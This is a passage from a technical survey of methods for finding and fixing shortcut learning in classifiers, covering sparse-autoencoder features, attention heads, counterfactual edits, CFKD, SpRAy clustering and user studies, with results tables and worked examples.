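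For the skin-lesion archive, the method needed labels for only 25 benign lesions with a coloured patch and 25 without. For bird photographs, it needed 25 labelled pictures of one bird class on each background. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of the better of two rival methods, which used 25 examples from each of the four groups, 100 in all. AlexNet is an older image network, and ResNet-50 is a larger version of ResNet-18.

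| Data and network | Before | SAE, 50 labels | Best rival, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.3% | 27.7% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 51.6% | 47.0% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 81.8% | 78.4% |
| Birds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 45.6% | 58.4% |

The SAE method has the clearest advantage when labels are scarce. With 200 labelled examples per group, the better competing method reached 73.0% for ResNet-50 on skin lesions, close to the SAE's result. The SAE method's performance also depends on the network. Ahsan and colleagues attribute this to differences in how clearly particular dictionary features encode the shortcut.

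They used no labelled examples of malignant lesions with patches, which were the cases the original classifier got wrong. But they did need benign lesions without patches. If every benign lesion had a patch and no malignant one did, they could only compare benign lesions with patches to malignant lesions without them. As with the ruler probe, the features most correlated with the patch would then include features of the lesion itself, and muting them would make the diagnosis less accurate.

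### Attention heads that read an actor's name

Some shortcuts pass through a few attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word's position to another. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to classify reviews as positive or negative. Although only about 0.3% of the training reviews contained these names, inserting the name associated with the wrong class lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33%.

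To trace the cause, the researchers ran the model on a review once with the actor's name and once with a neutral name, then copied activations from the second run into the first, one component at a time. Early layers added information at the name's position, and a few attention heads in the last two layers used it to move the prediction towards a class. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the evidence for a class at the name's position couldn't depend on any later words in the review.

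Switching off such heads reduced the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6 and hardly changed accuracy on the original reviews. Almost all of the remaining loss was in negative reviews with the "positive" actor's name, where the loss was still 11 points.

Eshuijs and colleagues also used the heads to score words in a new way. They multiply a head's attention to each word by how far the information at that word would move the prediction towards one class, then add up the results over the relevant heads. These scores separated the shortcut names from neutral ones better than integrated gradients did, and took a single run of the model. But the study covers only names, which have a definite position in the text. A style that runs through the whole passage may not depend on a few heads. Later heads can also sometimes compensate for those that an auditor switches off.

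### Shortcuts written as small programs

UNMASK, the pipeline that found nine shortcuts in BERT, represents candidate shortcuts as short programs instead of directions or heads. Ravuru and Srivastava give a language model some training examples without their labels and ask it for surface patterns. The model writes each pattern as a program that returns yes or no, such as one that checks whether the second sentence contains a negation. A statistical filter keeps the programs whose answers are associated with a class in two separate parts of the data.

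UNMASK first checks whether the classifier seems to rely on a pattern, then tests for a causal effect. One language model edits texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and another checks the edits. A pattern counts as a shortcut if the edits reliably lower the classifier's probability for the class associated with that pattern. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

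Film reviews served as a control, because the words strongly associated with positive reviews, such as words of praise, express what the classifier should detect. UNMASK tested 13 such patterns in two collections and classified none as shortcuts. In online comments labelled as toxic or not, it found ten patterns, six of which contained words for demographic groups. Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to build balanced groups and refitted BERT's last layer on them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier researchers had achieved with hand-labelled groups. With a different correction method, however, patterns found by counting words gave better results than UNMASK's.

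UNMASK can't find shortcuts based on style or topic, because no simple rule detects them. It can also miss a perfectly tied feature that a rule could detect. An optional filter discards any pattern that covers too much of a class, on the assumption that the pattern is part of the class's definition. The next check requires conflict cases, which a perfectly tied feature doesn't have, so the feature would be dropped before the editing stage, where edits could have created those cases.

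## Changing the input: counterfactuals and conflict cases

Editing inputs can supply the conflict cases that a dataset lacks. This allows the most direct test of whether a classifier relies on a feature, which is to change that feature, keep everything else the same, and run the classifier again. If a cow detector's score falls when the grass is replaced with sand, the detector was using the grass.

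### Measuring the change

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, express reliance as a drop in the class score. For a picture x, a cue q and the class c that the network predicts for x,

Δ = z_c(x) − z_c(x without q)

where z_c is the network's score for class c before it rescales the scores. A positive Δ means that the cue supported the prediction, even if the predicted class stays the same.

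An auditor can get the second picture in three ways. One is to collect real conflict cases, such as photographs of cows on sand. These are realistic but rare, and they may differ from ordinary cow photographs in other ways. Another is to edit one feature of the picture, by hand or with a program, and leave the rest of the scene unchanged, as Nauta and colleagues did with the coloured patches. The third is to have a generator search for a change that alters the prediction. Nobody has to name the feature beforehand, but the generator may change several features at once.

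The change has to be made to the input or an early layer. Wang and Lu also replaced the activations at a cue's location with those from a picture without the cue. This undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but not in later ones, by which point information about the cue had spread to other locations.

A test that counts only changed predictions can miss a shortcut when several cues support the same answer. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight added cues, such as a coloured border. Changing one cue rarely changed the prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. In three of five runs, this test found no shortcuts, while a test based on the size of the score change found all eight.

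### Removing people from tennis photographs

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) applied the edit test to COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. Most COCO photographs with a tennis racket also show a person. When the researchers covered the people in photographs that contained both, the network's prediction about the racket changed 63% of the time.

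Photographs rarely contain grey boxes, so the box itself may have caused some of these changes. But unedited photographs show the same pattern. The network detected 86.6% of rackets when a person was present and 41.2% when nobody was. Rackets without people may be harder to see for other reasons, such as lying half hidden on the ground, but that can't explain the effect of the edits.

When the researchers removed the person from one photograph, the network missed the racket, and it still reported a racket when they removed the racket and left the person. Yet a gradient map for that photograph suggested that the network wasn't using the person. The edit test can also find cues that count against a class, since a network can learn, for example, that a cat in the picture means there is no tie.

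Plumb and colleagues then retrained the network with edited pictures. They illustrate the procedure with 200 pictures, 90 with both objects, 90 with neither, and 10 with each object alone. Adding 80 edited pictures to each of the two small groups brings all four groups to 90. Half of the edited pictures are made by removing an object and half by adding one. If the researchers had only covered people next to rackets with grey boxes, every grey box would have appeared with a racket, and the network could have learned to use the box to predict the racket.

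Across COCO, retraining made networks more accurate on test data in which the second object gave no information about the first. It also narrowed the accuracy gaps between photographs with and without the second object. The researchers measured both on unedited photographs, so a network couldn't score well by recognising traces of editing.

### Suppressing one of two shortcuts

A class may have more than one secondary feature, and correcting for one can make a network rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a background, and another object on the right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. In training, the background (e.g. an alley or a forest road) and the object (e.g. a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the class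 95% of the time. Because the two cues vary independently, both conflict with the car in only 0.25% of the pictures, or about 20 out of 8,000.

The table compares ordinary training with Group DRO, which gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss, and with Last Layer Ensemble, the researchers' own method. The last three columns give the percentage points lost when the named cues conflict with the car.

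| Training | Accuracy on data like the training data | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

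With labels for the background only, Group DRO reduced the loss from conflicting backgrounds but more than doubled the loss from conflicting objects. With labels for the object only, the reverse happened. A team that tested only for the shortcut it had corrected would have seen a clear improvement and missed the increased loss from the other shortcut.

Last Layer Ensemble trains one final layer on the original images, one on images with swapped backgrounds, and one on images with swapped objects. It then weights the layers' outputs according to which kind of image the input resembles. The method needs no labels for the cues, but someone has to know what both cues are and be able to cut them out of the images.

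Alavi explains the side effect with a formula that adds the cues' contributions. Suppose the car contributes 3 to the correct class, the background 2 and the object 4, with a minus sign for the background or object when it conflicts with that class. If only the object conflicts, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 and the answer is right. If the network then stops using the background, which happened to offset the object, the total falls to 3 − 4 = −1 and the answer is wrong. When both cues conflict, the same change raises the total from −3 to −1, so the worst case improves even as another group gets worse. The table fits this account, since both one-label versions of Group DRO did better than ordinary training when both cues conflicted.

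The same thing happened in Alavi's pictures of birds, where the secondary features were the background and a watermark. Training on pictures with swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark conflicted with the bird's class, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Swapping both secondary features raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

On UrbanCars, Alavi reports a worst-group accuracy of 20.0% for ordinary training, 80.5% for Group DRO with labels for both cues, and 94.1% for training on exact edits of both cues. Alavi used ResNet-50, as Li, Evtimov and colleagues had, so these scores reflect progress in training methods, not in models. Training on edits made by an image generator gave 72.0%. Alavi found that only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background to the other type. Failed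 edits would also mislead an auditor, because an unchanged prediction is then no evidence that the network ignores the background.

### The carton watermark

Li, Evtimov and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the carton photographs in the standard test set do. The researchers made a new test set, ImageNet-W, by adding a translucent line of Chinese text to every photograph in the standard one.

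ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The average loss across all tested models was 10.7 points. Larger models lost less, but all showed the effect. A version of CLIP, a model that learns from captioned web images, lost 3.6 points overall and gained 16 on cartons. Its training data also contained cartons with watermarks.

The carton shortcut probably accounts for less than a third of ResNet-50's drop in accuracy. The average probability it assigned to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so most of the new errors must have been predictions of other classes. The shape of the text also mattered, since a line of simpler Chinese characters lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only about 6 points.

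ImageNet also provides less evidence than UrbanCars that suppressing one shortcut strengthens another. Retraining ResNet-50's last layer on pictures with altered textures increased the gain on cartons from 30 to 36 points, but the test set contains only 50 cartons, so the difference amounts to three photographs.

There seem to be no published scores on the original ImageNet-W for models from 2025 or 2026. *SwordBench* (2026) uses an adapted version with ten classes, in which the watermark is a word such as "church" on a picture of something else. It reports results for CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model from Google) and DINOv2 (a Meta model trained on images alone), and suggests that DINOv2, unlike the other two, doesn't learn to use written hints. This version tests whether the meaning of a word misleads a model, which is different from the carton shortcut.

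### The smallest change that flips a prediction

An auditor who doesn't know which feature to change can use a program to search for it. Given an input x, a classifier f and another class y′, a counterfactual explainer looks for the input x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′ and x′ being realistic

where d measures the size of the change. Many programs instead minimise ℓ(f(x′), y′) + λ·d(x, x′), where the loss ℓ is small when the classifier chooses y′ and λ sets the penalty for large changes. Without the realism condition, the search often ends in an adversarial example, a faint pattern of noise that changes the prediction but shows a person nothing about the features involved.

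When features are tied, the nearest counterfactual can depend on how d measures change. Take the two-weight classifier again, with weights of 1 and 3 and an input of (1, 3), which scores 10. In straight-line distance, the nearest input with a score of zero is (0, 0). Both features shrink in the same proportion, just as they vary together in the data, so the counterfactual doesn't separate them. If d instead adds up the sizes of the changes to each feature, moving both to zero gives a distance of 1 + 3 = 4, while changing only the secondary feature, from 3 to −⅓, gives 3⅓. Under this measure, the nearest counterfactual changes only the feature with the larger weight.

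The realism condition can cause the same problem. A generator trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand may treat a cow on sand as unrealistic. For a cow on grass, the nearest acceptable counterfactual is then a camel on sand. Both the animal and the background have changed, so the auditor can't tell which one the classifier used.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) identifies this swap of one common combination for the other as a weakness of earlier explainers. The paper uses an explainer called Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which builds on a diffusion model, a type of image generator that removes noise step by step. SCE is designed to change only one feature in each counterfactual. When it makes several for the same picture, it blocks the directions it has already used, so the next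 one has to change something else.

### A teacher for the generated pictures

Even a clean counterfactual doesn't show whether the changed feature was the intended one, so someone has to judge that. Bender and colleagues turn these judgements into training data with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). For each training picture, SCE generates a counterfactual that the classifier assigns to the other class. A teacher then decides whether the counterfactual belongs to that class.

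Suppose a counterfactual changes only the watermark in the corner of a picture, and the classifier's prediction switches from "not smiling" to "smiling". The teacher rejects the new class, and CFKD adds the altered picture to the training set as a conflict case with its original label, "not smiling". If the mouth has changed, the teacher accepts the new class and CFKD discards the picture. After retraining, CFKD measures progress by the share of counterfactuals the teacher accepts instead of by ordinary test accuracy.

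The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and secondary feature. In the first four tasks, the secondary feature matched the class in 98% of the training pictures. The last task uses 1,507 real microscope pictures of ovarian follicles.

| Intended feature | Secondary feature | Before | Best rival | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
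| Smile | Opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Cell layers in a follicle | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The rival methods received perfect labels for the secondary feature, and CFKD doesn't use such labels. But CFKD's teacher in these tests was an oracle, a network trained on data from which the researchers had removed the artificial correlation. That training gave the oracle information the original classifier lacked, so the scores show what CFKD can do with a very good teacher.

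Bender and colleagues compared different teachers on the squares, with a weaker correlation and one round of retraining. The oracle helped most. A person who judged the pairs of pictures also improved the classifier, as did a program that checked whether the change fell on the square. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so the benefit came from correct judgements and not just from extra pictures. But anyone can judge the brightness of a square, so the test doesn't show how well people would do with tissue samples or with thousands of pictures.

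CFKD also worked on the squares when the two features were perfectly correlated in training. The counterfactuals showed what the classifiers had learned. In the examples shown, the original follicle classifier changed its answer when the follicle changed size. After retraining, SCE had to alter the cells inside the follicle to change the classifier's answer.

A few wrong labels can greatly reduce accuracy if another shortcut remains. In the experiment with birds and watermarks, Alavi swapped the backgrounds but deliberately let some edits replace the bird too, keeping the old label. With 5% of such errors, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. In these pictures the bird no longer matched the label and the background was random, but the watermark usually still matched, so training on them rewarded using the watermark. When the edits also varied the watermark, the network tolerated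 more errors.

### Five corrections under the same conditions

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other corrections on nine versions of these five tasks. Each method started from the same trained network and the same data, usually 800 training pictures with as few as eight in each rare group. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) refits the last layer on equal numbers from each group. P-ClArC removes the secondary feature's concept vector from the activations, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that vector. The averages in the table cover all nine versions, on which the uncorrected networks averaged 64.7%.

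| Method | Labels it needs | Average accuracy across groups | Versions improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Secondary feature, for some examples from all four groups | 68.8% | 8 of 9 |
| Group DRO | Secondary feature, for every example | 71.3% | 9 of 9 |
| P-ClArC | Secondary feature, for examples of one class with and without it | 75.2% | 9 of 9 |
| RR-ClArC | Same as P-ClArC | 78.9% | 8 of 9 |
| CFKD | None for the secondary feature, but a teacher's judgement of each counterfactual | 84.1% | 8 of 9 |

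With the oracle again as the teacher, CFKD did best on average, but this isn't independent confirmation. Delzer and Bender both worked on the earlier CFKD study, and CFKD's scores are identical on the five tasks the studies share.

CFKD failed on one version of the cancer task. Average accuracy stayed at 75.4%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The generated tissue images looked plausible to Delzer and Bender, who lacked the pathology knowledge to tell what was wrong with them.

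The ranking partly reflects how few conflict cases were available. DFR usually had only 32 pictures for refitting, and the network had already memorised most of them, so refitting had almost no loss left to reduce. On the follicle data, where it had 372 pictures, DFR raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. DFR also did well in Alavi's tests, which had far more training data, reaching a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% on UrbanCars.

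Label quality also mattered. Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels inferred by grouping similar heatmaps, but obtained usable labels for only five of the nine versions. On the follicles, RR-ClArC's average accuracy fell from 79.8% with true labels to 68.8% with inferred ones, below that of the uncorrected network.

### Classifiers that disagree

All five corrections start from one finished classifier. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, the method by Lee and colleagues that separated digits from photographs of cars and trucks, instead trains several classifiers at once so that people can compare the rules that fit the data. The classifiers share most of a network but have separate output layers, called heads. The first term in the loss trains every head to fit the labelled examples. The second penalises the heads for giving related answers on unlabelled examples. The third keeps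 each head's mix of predicted classes close to the expected one, so a head can't differ from the others just by putting everything in one class.

The measure of relatedness is mutual information. For the answers a and b of two heads, it is

I = Σ p(a, b) · log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

With two equally common classes, I is 0 if the two heads' answers are independent and 1 bit if one head's answer determines the other's. Suppose the unlabelled photographs show equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If both heads recognise the animal, they always agree and I is 1 bit. If one head uses the animal and the other uses the ground, they agree half the time and I is 0. Training the heads to reduce I therefore pushes them towards different features. The auditor can then choose between the heads by labelling a few of the photographs on which they disagree.

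The method needs unlabelled conflict cases. If the features are perfectly correlated in the unlabelled photographs, as they are in the labelled ones, the penalty can't make two heads disagree without making one of them wrong.

Too many conflict cases can also be a problem. If all the unlabelled photographs show cows on sand or camels on grass, the animal head and the ground head always give opposite answers. Each answer then determines the other, so I is 1 again and the penalty is as large as if the heads always agreed. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that methods of this kind are very sensitive to the mix of unlabelled data.

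The method can also miss the right rule when a class requires both features, as "iced coffee" does. Suppose hot coffee, iced coffee, hot tea and iced tea are equally common in the unlabelled pictures. A head that detects coffee and a head that detects ice then have a mutual information of 0, while a head that requires both features and a head that accepts either have a mutual information of about 0.12 bits. The penalty therefore favours the two single-feature rules, neither of which is right for "iced coffee". An auditor who labels one hot coffee and one iced tea would find that each head gets one of them wrong, and would at least know that the correct rule was missing.

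## Finding a shortcut nobody suspected

Most of the tests so far check for a shortcut that someone already suspected. Nauta and colleagues pasted coloured patches into photographs because they thought the patches might matter, and TCAV can only score concepts that someone has chosen in advance. To discover an unsuspected shortcut, an auditor has to start with a classifier and some data and find a feature worth testing. Heatmaps may help because nobody has to name a feature to make one, but according to Adebayo and colleagues, the reported successes of explanation methods often involve shortcuts that researchers already knew or suspected.

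### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from X-rays of the hand, grading arthritis from X-rays of the knee, and telling dog breeds apart. To create a shortcut, they added an artificial signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

To check whether a network had learned the signal, the researchers took test pictures that it didn't assign to the marked class, added the signal, and counted how many switched to that class. They considered a network to be relying on the signal if more than 85% of the pictures switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

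The researchers then compare attribution maps using three measures, where 1 means the maps are identical. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

*Known-signal detection* takes a network that relies on the signal and compares its maps for pictures containing the signal with ideal maps that mark only the signal. *Cause for concern* compares this network's maps with those of a normal network on pictures without the signal. If they look alike, an auditor who sees only ordinary pictures gets no warning. *False alarm* makes the same comparison on pictures with the signal. If those maps look alike, the normal network will seem to rely on a signal it doesn't use.

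The table gives the results on hand X-rays for two of the four attribution methods. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that passes only positive values back through the network.

| Measure | Gradient, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided backpropagation, tag | Guided backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
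| False alarm (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

Both methods marked the tag fairly well and the blur badly. They also marked the tag when the network ignored it. In the dog pictures, plain gradients matched the tag's position slightly better for normal networks (0.76) than for networks that relied on the tag (0.71). This fits what Clark and colleagues later found for watermarks.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that maps of ordinary pictures would not alert anyone to the shortcut. This is plausible for guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed. The gradient's score of 0.37 is harder to interpret, because on the paper's scale it means the maps looked rather different. Maps from two normal networks with different starting weights might differ just as much, but the measure doesn't include that comparison as a baseline.

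TCAV produced fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them among the concepts, but it missed the blur even when they included it. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores didn't differ detectably between normal networks and those that relied on a shortcut. So an auditor who tests only anatomical concepts can get a normal-looking result from a network that depends on a tag.

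Training-point ranking worked for all three signals, including the blur, but only on test pictures that contained the signal. For those pictures, more of the top-ranked training examples had the same signal when the network relied on it. A common quality check for such rankings measures the share of top examples that belong to the test picture's class. This share rose when the network relied on the signal, so the check could make an auditor more confident in a faulty network.

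The researchers also tried a method that cuts pictures into segments and uses the segments as candidate concepts, so nobody has to name the concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

### Two hundred people judge a classifier

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers using explanations. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 said they had no familiarity with the field. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the others. The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad is an explanation method that averages the gradient over many noisy copies of a picture.

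| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Relying, no warning | Relying, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who had not been warned did not conclusively reject the relying classifiers, whichever explanation they saw, and among those who had been warned, only TCAV users did. With SmoothGrad, participants rated relying classifiers 3, the middle of the scale and one point lower than normal classifiers, so the maps may have raised some doubt.

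This is good evidence that a heatmap alone doesn't help people find a shortcut they don't already suspect. It is weaker evidence about specialists, who might notice an odd detail that people without machine learning experience would miss. It also doesn't show whether the explanations lacked the necessary information or people overlooked it.

### Patterns that a program can see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues addressed that question in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by replacing the person with a program. For each of three artifacts (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, all on artificial pictures of simple shapes. They then used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train a second classifier to tell, from a single explanation, whether the network relied on the artifact. The score is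 this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

All three types of explanation scored above 0.5 for every artifact on both sets of pictures. Heatmaps and influential training examples did best, and extracted concepts did worst. Noise was harder to detect than the square or the stripe. On one set of pictures, the program often reached 100% accuracy from heatmaps. It was highly accurate even for pictures that didn't contain the artifact and came from classes that the artifact had never marked. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would have helped a person, but this is their own impression, not the result of a user study.

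Their score, accuracy, is also easier to interpret than the earlier measures because it has the same meaning for heatmaps and lists of training examples. Adebayo and colleagues needed a different similarity measure for each type of explanation, so their results can't show which of the two contains more information.

However, the experiment doesn't provide a tool for discovering shortcuts. The program learned from 70 networks with the same artifact it later had to detect, but an auditor with one suspicious classifier has no such collection. A useful detector would have to learn from many kinds of shortcut and then recognise a new one.

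### Grouping the maps of a whole class

People also miss shortcuts because they look at too few maps. If 2% of a class's pictures carry a tag, a person who inspects maps for 30 randomly chosen pictures has a 55% chance of seeing no tag. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), the automatic grouping method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used in their study of horse pictures, avoids this by sorting the maps for every picture in a class into groups of similar ones. A person then looks at a few examples from each group.

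SpRAy first makes an LRP map for each picture and shrinks all the maps to the same small size. It then calculates how similar each pair of maps is. Delzer and Bender give one common formula for two maps h₁ and h₂:

similarity = exp(−‖h₁ − h₂‖² / 2σ²)

Identical maps have a similarity of 1, and σ sets how quickly the value falls as the maps become more different. If S is the table of all the similarities and D contains its row totals, the next step is to find the eigenvalues of

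L = I − D⁻¹S

The number of eigenvalues close to zero is the number of well-separated groups, and a large jump marks where to stop counting.

Suppose there are four horse pictures, two with a tag and two without, and each map is reduced to two numbers, the relevance of the horse and the relevance of the tag. If the classifier relies on the tag whenever there is one, the maps might be (1, 0) for the pictures without a tag and (0.1, 0.9) for those with it. With σ = 0.5, the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.04 between the pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.08, 1 and 1, and two of them are close to zero, so there are two groups.

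On the real horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups for the Fisher vector classifier. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it used the photographer's tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network, which had seemed sound on horses. The network accepts only square pictures, so a program had padded the borders of the others. For aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise them. Nobody had suspected this, even though Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. When they changed how the program padded the pictures, the network's output changed strongly.

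A person can compare the eigenvalues for 20 classes, but not easily for the 1,000 in ImageNet. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds a score that ranks classes automatically. The score is high when the groups within a class lie far apart compared with the spread inside each group. An auditor can start with the highest-scoring classes, but a high score only means that the classifier treats some members of the class differently, so someone still has to decide whether the difference is a problem.

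SpRAy can also use maps from deeper layers, where the scores belong to internal features rather than pixels. Delzer and Bender point out that this can separate features that overlap in the image, such as a texture and a colour cast, which ordinary heatmaps can't do.

### When every member has the feature

Delzer and Bender illustrate SpRAy with handwritten digits. Half the zeros are red, while the remaining zeros and all other digits are white. The maps for the zeros form two clear groups, because the classifier recognises the red zeros by their colour and the white ones by their shape. If every zero were red, there would be no second group.

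The four horse pictures illustrate the same problem. If all four have a tag, every map is (0.1, 0.9), every similarity is 1, and the eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1 and 1. A classifier that used only the horse would produce four maps of (1, 0) and the same eigenvalues. The ranking by Anders and colleagues can likewise give a low score to a class whose members all share the shortcut, so an auditor who works down the list may never reach that class.

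In a backdoor attack, someone adds a mark to training pictures from several classes and relabels them all as one class. Anders and colleagues describe a method for finding backdoors that looks for these pictures as outliers, such as a marked 3 among the zeros. A tied feature produces no such outliers, because every picture with the feature really belongs to the class.

Clustering can still work when every picture in a class has the feature, because SpRAy groups pictures by how their maps differ, and those maps can differ even then. The photographer's tag formed two groups because its position depended on the picture's shape, so it could have formed two groups even if every horse picture had carried it. A feature can also vary in strength. Delzer and Bender put a watermark on every portrait in one of their datasets and varied only its opacity. In the maps they show, the classifier sometimes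 didn't use the mouth when the watermark was bold.

Even a single group can reveal a shortcut if a person looks at it. If every map in a class is bright on a tag in the corner, any one of them gives a viewer reason to suspect the tag. But the user study suggests that people may miss even this, and if the shortcut is a blur or a colour, the maps may show nothing distinctive.

Conversely, a few exceptions may not be enough for clustering to work. In the comparison of five correction methods, the heatmap-based labels came from SpRAy, which didn't always produce usable ones. Delzer and Bender attribute its difficulties to complex features and severe imbalance. Some of their rare groups had only eight pictures. If SpRAy links each map to its ten most similar ones, as some versions do, a map from a group of eight can link to only seven others in its group. At least three of its links must go to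 maps outside the group, which makes the group harder to separate.

An auditor can get around the limit by adding pictures of the class from another source. If some of the new zeros are white, they can form the missing group, and nobody has to know beforehand that colour matters. But this works only if the other source doesn't have the same correlation.

### Comparing a class with the other classes

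A feature that every member of a class shares can still stand out if other classes lack it. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) compare classes in this way to find shortcuts in sound classifiers. Given a classifier and 30 recordings per class, their method produces a short list of named sounds for each class.

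The method first builds a kind of attribution map over time. It divides each recording into tenth-of-a-second segments, silences different combinations of them, and fits a simple model to predict the classifier's output from which segments are silenced. It keeps only the most important tenth of the recording. Six audio-language models, which describe sounds in words, then write captions for what remains.

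A text-only language model reads the captions and proposes five concepts per class. Each concept must appear in several captions and be distinctive of the class. For ambulances, "siren" would qualify, but "street noise" would not if it also occurred in other classes. The method keeps only concepts that emerge from the captions of at least three of the six models.

To test the method, the researchers trained five classifiers on recordings in which every example of one class also contained a second sound that was absent from the other classes. They counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier did significantly worse on recordings without the second sound. Recall in the table is the average of the classifier's accuracy on target recordings and its accuracy on other recordings.

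| Class and second sound | Recall with second sound | Recall without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter, applause |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

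The classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts, and the method clearly identified three of them. It described the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound", so an auditor would have to listen to identify it. The dog classifier hadn't learned to use the fifth, a clock, and the method didn't report one. These results are evidence that a shortcut can be discovered even when every member of the class has the secondary feature.

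The evidence that the method avoids false alarms is weaker. The captions might mention laughter during applause just because it is audible in the important segments, whether or not the classifier uses it. The researchers also trained classifiers on recordings without the second sounds, and the method named none of those sounds when it explained these classifiers. But if the recordings used for the explanations were similarly clean, there was no laughter to name. A stricter test would explain these classifiers on recordings that contain laughter, as the false-alarm measure does for pictures. The dog classifier is the only control of this kind, and a ticking clock may be easier to overlook than a voice.

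The method also produced the concepts "explosion" and "beep" for a classifier trained on applause without laughter. Bolaños and colleagues think the captioning models mislabeled dense clapping as an explosion and cut-off music as a beep. Another concept for that classifier, "crowd noise", may be a shortcut that nobody planted, since 21 of the 30 recordings had labels related to crowds.

Comparison with other classes can also miss shortcuts. If two of five classes contain street noise, the method may discard it as not distinctive, although a classifier could still use it to separate those two classes from the other three.

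### Asking people what belongs to a class

Neither clustering nor contrast can determine whether a feature is part of what the class means. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2022) left that decision to people, as SHIFT later did with dictionary features. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because the neurons of such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise.

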